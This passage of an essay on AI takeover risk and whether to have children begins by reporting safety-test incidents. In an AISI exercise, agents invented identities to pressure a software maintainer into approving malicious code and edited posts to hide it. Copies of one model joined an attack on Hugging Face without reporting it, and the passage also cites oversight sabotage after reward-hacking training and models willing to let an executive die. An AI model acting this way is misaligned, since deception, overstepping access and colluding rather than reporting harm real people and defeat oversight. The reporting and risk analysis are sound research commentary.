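Later that month, AI agents tried to deceive real people during an exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The agents had to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

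In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it, and narrowly.

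Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that it did so to complete its task. The task was hard, and a mistake in the instructions sometimes made it look impossible to complete legitimately. That can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI doesn't yet know whether the agents understood that the people were real. If they thought the people were part of the exercise, the deception is less damning, though it would have affected the maintainer in much the same way.

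Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI, and that some of the attempts to compromise outside systems succeeded.

### Evidence of good behaviour

Most of the agents AISI tested behaved well, with no such actions in the other 112 runs. No agent tried to break out of the sealed environment separating it from AISI's systems. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, although it wasn't studying ordinary use. This evidence is more credible than a company's assurance because AISI doesn't sell the models.

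Hubinger, of Anthropic, also called the risk from present models low, even as he warned of extinction within a decade. These statements are compatible because a model with bad goals is still low-risk if it can't do much harm. A low rating therefore depends on a model's capabilities as well as its goals, and is little guide to the risk from a more capable successor. This rating also came from an employee of a company that makes such models.

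Some methods of preventing misbehaviour work at least partly. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that a particular kind of bad behaviour is acceptable in that context. The model can then learn from examples of that behaviour without misbehaving more generally. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by other researchers in which this method cut emergent misalignment in one OpenAI model from about 20% to about 3%. Anthropic has used it in training its own models.

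Dubiński and colleagues, who include the discoverer of emergent misalignment, found that inoculation prompting can also leave misbehaviour hidden in a model. Prompts that resembled the special instruction could bring it back, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker, but didn't disappear, when the model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies train models. The researchers still think the method may be worth using if developers know its limits.

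### From these models to a far more capable one

Good behaviour in tests puts a limit on how common bad behaviour can be, but often not a very low one. If something never happens in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about

3 ÷ n

None of the actions AISI describes was an attempt to kill anyone. If its 122 runs were independent, that would only show that such attempts happen in less than about 2.5% of runs like these. Ten thousand runs without such an attempt would lower that limit to 0.03%. But if companies then ran the system a million times a day, it could still make as many as 300 attempts daily.

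The formula also assumes that the tests resemble the situation people are worried about. They don't resemble a takeover, because no model has yet had a realistic chance of taking control of the world. An AI's record in ordinary work, however good or bad, can't show what it would do with such a chance. The Hugging Face agents broke into a company to try to pass a test, which is very different from overthrowing governments.

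The incidents weaken the hope that an AI will stop if it understands that an action is wrong, because many of the Hugging Face agents understood this and carried on. They also weaken LeCun's expectation that good AI systems will help contain rogue ones. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, and none reported it to a human. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, so they were likely to make the same mistake, and a mixture of models from different companies might have done better. But a company that uses copies of one model to watch one another shouldn't count on them to disagree.

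Greater ability could make this behaviour less common or more dangerous. A more capable AI would find fewer tasks impossible, so it would have less reason to cheat, and it might better understand what people wanted. But it would be better at deceiving people when it did cheat, and AISI's worst case ended well only because a person wasn't fooled.

The incidents look much more like indifference than malice. They fit the argument that more access and information would help an AI pursue almost any goal. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Ordinary training is more likely to accidentally teach a model to cheat like this than to accidentally include thousands of examples of sabotage or deliberately bad advice.

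The agents treated Hugging Face much as the farmer treats the meadow, as something in the way. They didn't have to choose between finishing their task and keeping someone alive. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident should cover whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. The investigation at OpenAI didn't cover that question. The most direct evidence is still Anthropic's test, in which most of the models were willing to cause the fictional executive's death.

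## How the risk falls across a child's life

How dangerous AI is to a particular child depends partly on when it becomes capable of taking control. A takeover in 2028 would happen while she was learning to talk, and one in 2098 after she had retired. To add up the risk over her life, one takes each year separately:

her risk = sum over all years of P(arrival that year) × P(takeover | arrival that year) × P(outcome | takeover)

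"Arrival" means the appearance of the first AI that could take control of the world. The outcome might be extinction or only the child's own death, and it counts only if it happens before she would otherwise have died. The last two factors can vary with the year of arrival, so an AI that arrives in 2060 may be safer or more dangerous than one that arrives in 2030.

A strict calculation would also multiply each year's term by the chance that she is still alive. At the 2023 US death rates used in the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, 99% of children reach 18, but only 78% of women and 67% of men reach 73. The correction is therefore tiny in childhood but noticeable by 2100.

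### Her age at the forecast dates

The forecasts with the earliest dates changed considerably during 2026. In the AI Futures Project's April update, Lifland moved his median date for the automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo moved his to mid-2028, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

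Then METR published its findings at Anthropic. In November, every forecaster in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably exist at some point in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The forecasters published quickly and admit that their modelling may contain mistakes, but they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

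| Date | Her age | Whose date | What arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| Mid-2028 | 1 | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder |
| Mid-2030 | 3 | Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder |
| 2033 | 6 | 59 AI safety leaders | AI that can do over 90% of jobs |
| 2042 | 15 | AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers | Machines that can do every task |
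| 2047 | 20 | LEAP superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 |
| 2050 | 23 | LEAP experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 |

None of these dates is for AI that could take control, and most are medians, which can have a very wide range around them. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195, when the child would be 168. His dates have since moved earlier, but even a forecaster known for early dates allowed that she might never see it. Headlines tend to give the early end of the range. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that experts say superintelligent AI "may" arrive as soon as 2027, which they could say while thinking it probably won't.

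### The risk per year

Estimates for different periods are easier to compare as yearly rates. If the risk is p over n years and is the same every year, then

yearly rate = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

The last column of the table gives the age at which an American man has the same risk of dying within a year from ordinary causes.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Man's age |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: 10% for extinction within ten years (he said "more than") | 1.05% | 59 |
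| AI safety leaders: 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 0.39% | 45 |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress: 5% for a catastrophe killing over a tenth of people by 2050 | 0.21% | 30 |
| LEAP experts, slow progress: 2% for the same catastrophe by 2100 | 0.03% | 13 |

Only Hubinger's estimate is purely about everyone dying.

A yearly risk of 1% would increase a child's chance of dying far more, in proportion, than a 59-year-old man's. In the Social Security Administration table, an eight-year-old boy has a 0.012% chance of dying within a year, and an eight-year-old girl has a 0.010% chance. About 0.8% of boys and 0.7% of girls die before they are ten, most of them in the first year of life. If Hubinger is right, AI is more than ten times as likely as all other causes combined to kill a child born today in her first ten years.

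Past generations of children faced worse odds of survival. Around 1900, nearly one in five American children died before the age of five, or close to 4% a year. For most of history, roughly half of all children died before growing up. Even with an additional 10% risk from AI, a child born today would be more likely to reach her tenth birthday than almost any child born before modern medicine. But extinction would leave no survivors, whereas families who lost a child in 1900 usually had other children who lived.

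### A risk concentrated around one event

Yearly rates misrepresent a danger that comes mainly from one event, though they are useful for comparison. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous situation, such as being exposed to asteroid strikes, and adds up for as long as the situation lasts. A step risk comes from a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

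Suppose such an event will happen exactly once in the next ten years and carries a 10% risk of extinction. At a constant rate, the child would face a risk of about 1% every year. But if nothing has happened after nine years, she still faces the whole 10% in the final year, and if the event happens in the third year and goes well, she faces no further risk from it. By contrast, a man of 59 who has a 1% risk of dying this year will have a slightly higher risk next year. Quiet years before the event therefore show very little about how dangerous it will be.

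McAleese expects total existential risk to stop rising soon after superintelligence arrives, because by then either a catastrophe will have happened or an aligned superintelligence will be powerful enough to prevent one. This is probably too simple, since a misaligned AI might wait years before trying to seize power, and an aligned one might have no authority to stop people from building a misaligned one. McAleese also considers a future in which computers are so cheap and powerful that anyone can create a superintelligence at home, which would again be a state risk, and a very large one.

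The danger to the child is therefore likely to be low at first, high for an unknown number of years after AI becomes capable of a takeover, and lower again if people get through those years.

### One forecaster's figures

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt also works. In 2026 he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would happen to people afterwards. Multiplying his 35% by the 25% for extinction and 50% for deaths in Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research gives

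extinction: 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%

a given person's death: 0.35 × 0.50 = 17.5%

For comparison, a 20-year-old American man in insured work has a 17% chance of dying before normal retirement age, according to Maleh, Yaw and Bosley (2026), in *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers*. That risk is spread over more than four decades and is highest towards the end.

Shlegeris's estimate is for a takeover within ten years, but Greenblatt's extinction can come up to 300 years after the takeover. On these figures, the chance that a takeover by 2036 leads to extinction in her lifetime is therefore at most 9%. The 17.5% has no deadline. It is also an average over people of all ages, and a young child might do worse than average. If an AI's factories made the planet uninhabitable 40 years after a takeover, most of today's pensioners would already have died of other causes, but she would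 be in her forties or early fifties.

Both results leave out takeovers after 2036, and they depend heavily on the share of people expected to die in a takeover. Another writer, replying to Greenblatt, put that share at 89%, which would raise the child's risk of death from 17.5% to 31%.

### Early and late arrival

Some invented numbers can show how much timelines matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction once AI capable of a takeover arrives, and that extinction, if it happens, follows soon after. In the fast case, such AI is 90% likely to arrive by the time a child born today is 18 and 95% likely to arrive within her lifetime. In the slow case, these chances are 30% and 85%.

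| | Arrival by age 18 | Extinction by age 18 | Arrival in her lifetime | Extinction in her lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 18% | 95% | 19% |
| Slow | 30% | 6% | 85% | 17% |
| Slow, with the risk halved | 30% | 3% | 85% | 8.5% |

In the first two rows, the timeline to AGI changes the risk in childhood by a factor of three but hardly changes the risk over her whole life. If AGI takes until 2050, that is reassuring mainly about her school years.

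She would still live longer on average if arrival came later. Suppose she would otherwise live to 85, arrivals in her childhood come at an average age of five in the fast case and ten in the slow one, and arrivals in her adulthood come at 45. She would then lose about 15 years of expected life in the fast case and 9 in the slow one.

The third row assumes that people use the extra time to make AI safer, so its arrival has only a 10% chance of causing extinction. That lower chance reduces her lifetime risk far more than the later date does. If the chance stayed at 20%, the later date would reduce her lifetime risk by only two percentage points. Halving the chance reduces it by another 8.5 points.

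### Whether more time would halve the risk

McAleese offers a rough way to check the third row. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. By that rule, the risk would be 42% if superintelligence were built in 2030, when she would be in early childhood, and half that, 21%, if it were built in 2051, when she would be in her twenties.

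This makes the halving plausible but does little to confirm it. McAleese calls both of his numbers very uncertain, and nobody has measured the rate. Progress could slow as researchers solve the easier problems first, or speed up as more people join the field. Research also becomes more useful when researchers can be confident that the AI they study resembles the one that will matter, so twenty years spent on the wrong kind of AI might achieve very little.

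*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead assumes that the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year. To halve in 20 years, the risk has to fall by 3.4% of its remaining value every year. If it falls by only 1% a year, 20 years of work reduces a 20% risk to about 16%, and the slow case is much closer to the second row of the table than to the third.

Delay also leaves the child exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to put the combined state risk from dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change at about 0.003% a year. His one-point gain from another year of alignment research is some 300 times larger, so these dangers alone would be no reason to hurry. But Ord's figures cover only existential catastrophes, so they leave out a nuclear war that killed a billion people but left civilisation able to recover. Such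 a war could easily kill the child, so the state risk to her is higher than 0.003%, and a parent should give it more weight than McAleese does.

New technologies other than AI are a stronger reason to hurry. Using Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers, McAleese gets a total risk of about 8% for this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence might protect people from these dangers if it were built first, but rushing to build it leaves less time to align it. McAleese would rather slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones. That requires a level of international cooperation that a war, or even bad relations between the major powers, could prevent.

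A delay could even make AI riskier when it arrives. If computers keep improving in the meantime, more groups will be able to afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no money for safety staff. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret projects or less cooperative countries, or it could come so early that people think it pointless and refuse to pause again later.

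The timing of a delay may matter more than its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. In his models, a pause of a few months to a few years at that stage is often best. If he is right, the child would gain more from a short pause just before deployment than from an equally long pause years earlier. To pause then, the leading company would need a large enough lead, or enough agreement with its rivals, to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping.

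### If AI lengthens her life

The calculation so far includes only the ways AI could shorten her life. AI might also lengthen it, and Bostrom argues that this could justify accepting a very high risk. He compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, where the disease stands for ageing and everything else that people now die of.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

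(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The limit is lower for a newborn, who has more years to lose. It falls to 94% for a child with 85 years left, which is close to what Bye and colleagues project for American children. If medicine achieves less and superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33% for the average person and 19% for the newborn.

The same arithmetic works with Shlegeris's and Greenblatt's figures. Suppose that AI has a 17.5% chance of killing her, at an average age of ten. To make up for this, it would have to add about 16 years to her life in the other 82.5% of cases. That isn't outlandish, since life expectancy has risen by more than that since 1900. But in some of those other cases she survives an AI takeover, and an AI that had just killed half of humanity might not do much to extend her life.

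Life expectancy may also be the wrong thing to maximise. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled the rest of their life or ended it immediately, and presumably even fewer parents would toss the coin for a child. When he gives extra years less value the longer a life already is, the optimal wait in his models becomes somewhat longer. He has also said that the 97% is only the break-even point under the model's assumptions, not a level of risk he considers acceptable.

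A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complains that the paper assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and predicts that people will quote it as a vague endorsement of developing AI faster. Bostrom replies that he is examining one consideration at a time and doesn't claim that only the interests of people now alive matter. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper says it doesn't support any particular policy.

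Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, worries that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to accept more risk from deploying AGI than would be good for humanity. By this reasoning, an 80-year-old has more reason to accept the risk than a baby, who can wait, because the 80-year-old may have little chance of living to see superintelligence unless it comes soon.

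In Bostrom's model the best time to wait, in years, is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching superintelligence today, r is the rate at which that risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are people's yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, it is best not to wait at all. Suppose that the risk is now 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so r is about 0.105. For the average person, with 40 years left, the best wait is eight months. For a newborn with 85 years left it is about seven years.

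Even that is probably too short for her, because the model uses the same risk of death at every age. It puts the newborn's chance of dying at 1.2% in each year of waiting, about a hundred times the real risk for an eight-year-old.

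## Whether the risk is a reason not to have a child

Bostrom's arithmetic is for a child who has already been born. Some people think the risk from AI is a good reason not to have one in the first place. Some of their reasons get stronger if AI that could take control is coming soon, and others don't depend on when it comes.

### A short life

In *Is the AI timeline too short to have children?*, the questioner feared that even a happy childhood would be "fundamentally false and devoid of meaning" if AI was going to end it, because a child's joy seemed inseparable from hope for the future. Several people replied that children's joy doesn't depend on such hope. One, who had a toddler, remembered enjoying books and games as a child without thinking about the future. Another asked whether all human lives are meaningless, since all of them are limited.

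These replies are convincing for small children, who live mostly in the present, but less so for a 16-year-old who has spent years preparing for an adult life she won't get, though she would still have had 16 years of life.

Julia Wise (2024), in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, says a reasonably happy life cut short is better than never being born. She thinks most children have a pretty good time from about the age of one, so even another 5, 10 or 20 years would be well worth having. When she asked her older children, they said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. Their answers are weak evidence, because nobody can ask children who were never born, and a child may not fully grasp the question.

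Someone in the online discussion asked whether people should have stopped having children in the past, when about half of all children died before growing up. If not, it is hard to see how a smaller risk from AI could settle the matter now. But those parents had no reliable contraception, so we can infer little about what they would have chosen from the fact that they had children.

There is also a difference between children who die separately and children who die together. If each of three children has an independent 50% chance of growing up, the chance that at least one does is

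1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

If an AI would kill either everybody or nobody, the chance that anyone survives is only 50%. This shared fate matters a great deal to parents who hope someone will outlive them, but it doesn't change any one child's chance of growing up, so it isn't a reason to think her life isn't worth starting.

An earlier date for the catastrophe does not change this argument much. At the 17.5% chance of death from AI that came from Shlegeris's and Greenblatt's figures, a child who would otherwise live to 85 has a life expectancy of about 72 years if AI would kill her at ten on average, and about 71 if it would kill her at three. A shorter timeline matters more if it also makes a catastrophe more likely, since people would have less time to make AI safe. It would also matter more if the catastrophe were so close that she would probably die as a baby, before the good years that Wise describes.

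One reply to the worry that children would suffer if AI killed them was that in most such scenarios everyone dies quickly. Nobody knows whether that is true, and if a machine economy left people hungry, they could take years to die. But a child who dies of an illness may suffer too, and few people conclude that she should never have had the happy years before it.

### A fate worse than death

Wise argues on the assumption that death is the worst that could happen. She says she hasn't properly thought through the possibility of something worse, and advises anyone who is undecided to think about it more. A commenter on her essay doubts that one can safely assume a reasonably happy life, and wonders what the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki would say.

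A simple sum shows how much this possibility could matter. Count each good year as +1. Suppose that a child has a 90% chance of 80 good years, a 9.9% chance of dying at ten after a good childhood, and a 0.1% chance of a terrible outcome such as long torment under a cruel ruler or a nearly aligned AI. If the terrible outcome is as bad as T good years are good, the expected value of her life is

0.90 × 80 + 0.099 × 10 − 0.001 × T = 72.99 − 0.001 × T

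This is positive unless T is more than about 73,000. If her torment lasted 90 years, each of those years would have to be about 800 times as bad as a good year is good. That is plausible if avoiding one day of torture would be worth giving up 800 good days, more than two years, and some people would say it is. If an AI kept her alive and suffering for 10,000 years, each year would need to be only about seven times as bad as a good one is good.

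The risk of early death hardly affects the result. If the child were certain to die at ten, the sum would still come to +10. The tiny chance of the terrible outcome can reverse it, though, and nobody has measured that chance. If the chance of 80 good years stays at 90%, the threshold changes like this:

| Chance of the terrible outcome | The sum is negative if T is more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7,300 |
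| 0.1% | 73,000 |
| 0.01% | 730,000 |
| One in a million | 73 million |

Hardly anyone can tell from introspection whether they think the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million, yet the threshold differs by a factor of a thousand between the two. Invented numbers can also favour having the child. If ten of the ninety percentage points went to a life of 1,400 good years, as in Bostrom's model, the first part of the sum would rise from about 73 to about 205. A one in a thousand chance of a million good years would add another 1,000. The answer then depends on how extreme an outcome someone is willing to imagine. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* offers a warning from charity work, in which many projects that sounded airtight failed spectacularly. People can at least check a charity's results, but they can't check whether the chance of torment is really one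 in a thousand.

A deeper objection to such sums is that, as the philosopher Karl Popper wrote, "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". Taken literally, this implies negative utilitarianism, the view that only the amount of suffering counts. Mogensen notes that Popper later rejected that reading, and that few philosophers now take the view seriously. One reason, raised by R. N. Smart, is that it would favour killing everybody painlessly to prevent further suffering. It would also rule out having any child, since every child experiences at least some minor pain.

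A more moderate view is that only extreme suffering can't be outweighed. On this view, no real chance of torment is small enough to accept, because even a tiny one counts for more than all the good years of a life. But children already faced a small chance of torture or agonising illness before anyone built AI, so the view already gave people a decisive reason not to have children, and AI only adds to it.

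A commenter on *Tentative reasons you might be underrating having kids* thinks it isn't good to put a number on people's value, though they are happy to use numbers to compare ways of helping people. This view avoids the unstable sum, but it gives a couple frightened of the terrible outcome no way to decide how much weight to give their fear.

A shorter timeline strengthens this argument a little. If AI that could keep people in torment arrives in 2050 instead of 2030, the child will most likely still be alive, so its chance of affecting her is much the same. But her suffering would start later, and people would have more time to prevent it.

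### Whether being born can wrong a child

Suppose that a girl has ten good years and then dies in an AI catastrophe. If her parents had waited for a safer time, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, and she would never have existed. Unless her life was so bad that it wasn't worth living, it is hard to say how their decision not to wait made her worse off, though it seems natural to say that they treated her unfairly by having her when they did.

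Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem. In one of his examples, a 14-year-old girl has a baby and gives it a poor start in life. She could have waited several years, had a different baby and given that one a better start. Most people think she has a reason to wait, although the child she has can't complain that waiting would have been better for him. Parfit agreed, and thought an outcome could be worse even if it was worse for nobody in particular.

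This changes the case against having a child in dangerous times but doesn't remove it. If a couple could have a child now who is likely to die at ten, or a different child later who is likely to reach 85, they have a reason to wait. But if they have the first child and her life is good, they have much less reason to feel guilty towards her. If they expect no safer time to come, they can't expect a later child to be luckier, so their choice is between this child and none. A short timeline may affect which of these choices the couple face, but it doesn't affect Parfit's reasoning.

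The procreation asymmetry is a more direct argument against having a child. On this view, creating a miserable person makes the world worse, while creating a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. A prospective parent might reason that having the child is wrong because the 0.1% chance of torment counts against it and the 99.9% chance of a life with good years in it counts for nothing.

Mogensen shows that the conclusion doesn't follow as easily as it seems to. It depends on the assumption that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. His counterexample compares three worlds, with a number for how well each person's whole life goes:

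| World | Person already alive | First new person | Second new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | – |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

B is A plus two lives that are just worth living, so by the asymmetry it is no worse than A. C has the same people as B, and the second new person gains more than the first one loses, so C seems better than B. If so, A can't be better than C. But C differs from A only in having one extra miserable life and one extra happy one. So someone who accepts the asymmetry has good reason to think the happy life counts for something when it comes with the miserable one.

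The example is about two people, and a risk to one child is slightly different because her good and bad outcomes can't both happen. The reasoning seems to carry over, but showing this takes a further argument. By the same reasoning, if creating a happy life is neutral and neutrality can cancel bad things, it can cancel good things too, so the asymmetry gives nobody a duty to have children for the children's sake.

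A shorter timeline barely changes this argument. On this view, a happy life adds nothing to the world whether it lasts ten years or 90, so the prospect of a longer happy life is no better a reason to have a child. Only the risk of a miserable life matters.

The antinatalist David Benatar thinks that it is better never to be born, and that even a very good life harms the person who has it. He claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over any life that contains pain, and no disadvantage.

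Mogensen thinks Benatar makes the same mistake about one life that others make about populations. A life in two halves could go in either of two ways. In one version, each half is mildly pleasant (+1 and +1), with no pain. Benatar accepts that this life is no worse than never existing. In the other, the first half is blissful and the second slightly unpleasant (+5 and −1). The mixed life is surely better than the painless one, so it can't be worse than never existing either. To avoid this result, Benatar would apparently have to deny that pain at one time is ever worth enduring for greater happiness at another, but people accept such pain whenever they train for a race.

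Even if Benatar is right, his conclusion would have applied just as well to a child born in 1926, so someone he persuades doesn't need to consider AI when deciding whether to have a child.

Consent is harder to deal with. An adult who takes a dangerous job has agreed to the danger, but nobody can ask a child beforehand whether she accepts the risks of being born. One answer is that parents may act on what she would probably say later, since most people are glad to be alive. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has questioned whether that is enough. She imagines a rich man who can't communicate with the people of an island and drops gold bars on them from the air. Nearly all of them gain, but one bar breaks a man's arm. The injured man may be better off overall and may even say he is glad it happened, but in her view the donor still owes him an apology. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient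 to save his life because he would otherwise suffer a worse harm, but parents can't justify having a child that way, since she would suffer no harm if she were never born.

A child can't agree to the risks she is born into. This is a good reason for parents to think they owe her a great deal. It is less clearly a reason not to have her, because the objection applies to every birth, and most people can't believe that all parents have done wrong. AI adds to the risk she hasn't agreed to. A short timeline makes the objection somewhat stronger, since she would face the danger before she was old enough to decide anything for herself, whereas a woman of 35 has some say in which risks she runs and in what her country does about AI.

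Consent also bears on the worried would-be parent's question about fault. One of the replies points out that parents who have a child now know only that AI might kill her, and parents have always known that something might. If AI did kill her, they would be responsible for having taken that chance on her behalf, and whether they deserved blame would depend on whether the chance was reasonable. The people who built the AI would be responsible for the danger itself.

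### What it costs the parents

Some people who think a short life would be good for the child still doubt that they could bear it themselves. The person who began the discussion asked how a parent could look at the children without already mourning them "from day 1". A parent answered that he doesn't mourn his daughter in advance, even though she will die eventually, because he has so much else about her to pay attention to. That may be harder for a parent who expects a child to die within ten years, and he himself made an exception for people who are terminally ill.

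If AI killed everyone at once, no parent would be left to grieve, so the suffering would come beforehand, as dread. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave a huge number of bereaved parents. Another participant warned that people who spend their time in anxious online communities tend to pick up the dread that others there seem to feel, whether or not the evidence has changed. The warning is sensible, although dread picked up this way may still be appropriate.

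People weigh this risk against what they value about having children. *Should you have children* collects their reasons, which include responsibility, having family around in later life, and helping to create the next generation. Several of these benefits take decades to arrive. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz says plainly that it still makes sense to have children, even though he thinks AI will very likely destroy everything of value if people build it soon. He writes that children make the world and their parents' lives better "even if the world then ends", and that he would much rather exist for a while than never exist.

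The parents' case depends most on dates, because the hard part of raising a child comes first. Someone in the discussion suggests estimating when the gains overtake the losses. As an invented example, suppose each of the first three years takes 2 units of happiness from the parents and every later year gives them 1. The gains would then equal the losses when the child is nine. If AGI arrived in 2050, when the child would be 23, the parents would be well past that point. A catastrophe in 2030 would come before it, unless the parents enjoyed the early years more than the example assumes.

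Parents can cope for a year or three with an exhausting routine that would be unbearable if it were permanent, so anyone who sees a substantial chance of disaster within two years has a good reason not to spend that time pregnant or with an infant. A person who had worked at MIRI for about four years took the possibility of disaster seriously but was having a child anyway. One person's choice doesn't show that the choice is wise, but it does show that not everyone who has worked with MIRI's leaders, who are among the most pessimistic people in the field, considers the risk a reason to remain childless.

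Another participant had decided against a second child, partly because having one would have interfered with work on reducing the risk. This person's estimate of the chance of advanced AI by 2040 had risen from 30% to more than 70%.

That argument applies to few people, but to them it can seem overwhelming. Suppose a researcher's career lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average. If having a child took a tenth of her working effort, and her effect shrank in proportion, it would mean 800 fewer lives saved on average. But the one-in-a-million figure is invented, just as the chance of torment was. By the same reasoning, she should also give up her friends and holidays, and if she did all that, she might not keep working long enough to help anybody.

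Wise thinks it is legitimate for such people to put the work first, and equally legitimate to decide about children however they want, even if they then work less. She fears that treating childlessness as a sign of dedication would damage the field, and suggests spending a lot of money on childcare as a compromise. She doubts that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers. Mowshowitz is more hopeful, saying that children teach their parents to think better about AI and that nobody can do creative work all day anyway. Neither offers data, but Wise's doubt fits better with how much time a baby takes. Mowshowitz would reconsider his advice only for a few people in unusually important positions, and tells his readers that they aren't among them.

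The argument from work is much stronger if the timeline is short. If how AI turns out depends on the next five years, a baby born in December 2026 will need the most attention just when her parents' work matters most. If it depends on the 2040s instead, she will be at university and need much less of their time.

The discussion also raises the question of how people who give up having children out of fear of AI will feel if no catastrophe comes. The blogger jefftk, in *Personal AI Planning*, gives a reason to take that case seriously. He expects that if AI becomes extremely capable, people will probably end up either rich or dead, no matter what they did with their savings or how well they prepared their children. Personal decisions therefore matter most if AI turns out to be no bigger a change than the internet.

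This works well for a pension but less well for the decision to have a child, because the child's existence would matter to her in all of those futures, including the bad ones. It does help with the parents' own regrets. A couple who wanted children and had none would feel the loss for decades in an ordinary future, but hardly at all in one where everybody died in 2031. The more likely early extinction seems to them, the less this regret should count.

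### Whether to wait

A couple who can't decide could wait a few years. By the end of 2029 they would know whether the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 had come true, and perhaps whether governments had agreed to slow down. They might still not know whether the first AI capable of taking control would be safe, which may become clear only when somebody builds it.

Waiting has a price, because fertility declines with age, in women slowly during the early thirties and faster from the late thirties on. Freezing eggs reduces this cost but doesn't guarantee a baby. Let q be the chance that the news is bad enough to put the couple off, and L the chance that waiting costs them a child they would still have wanted. Let V be how good it would be to have that child, and R how bad it would be to have had one already when the bad news came. Then waiting is better if

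q × R > (1 − q) × L × V

If q is 20% and R equals V, waiting is worthwhile as long as L is below 25%. L is much lower than that for a woman of 28 who waits three years, but it may well be higher for a woman of 40.

Those numbers are only an illustration, but the formula shows where people disagree. Someone who agrees with Wise that a short happy life is well worth starting would set R at or below zero, because she would still be glad she had the child after hearing the bad news. She would have no reason to wait, whatever her age. So waiting makes sense mainly for people who think, for the child's sake or their own, that having a child whose life is short would be a mistake.

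Delaying a birth does not protect a child from a catastrophe that comes at a fixed date. If everyone dies in December 2036, a child born in December 2026 lives ten years, and one born three years later lives seven. Waiting prevents a child's early death only if it leads the couple to have no child, or if the danger passes before the child is born.

If the critical period is close, waiting a few years could reveal a lot, and a couple in their twenties could still have children afterwards. If AGI arrives around 2050, as the median LEAP expert expects, a woman who is 30 now would be in her fifties before she knew the outcome. A shorter timeline therefore strengthens the case for waiting. But one participant in the discussion argued that a short timeline is a reason for anyone who is going to have children to have them soon. Parents would then have more time to enjoy their children, who would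 also be older and need less attention if AI began to change everything quickly.

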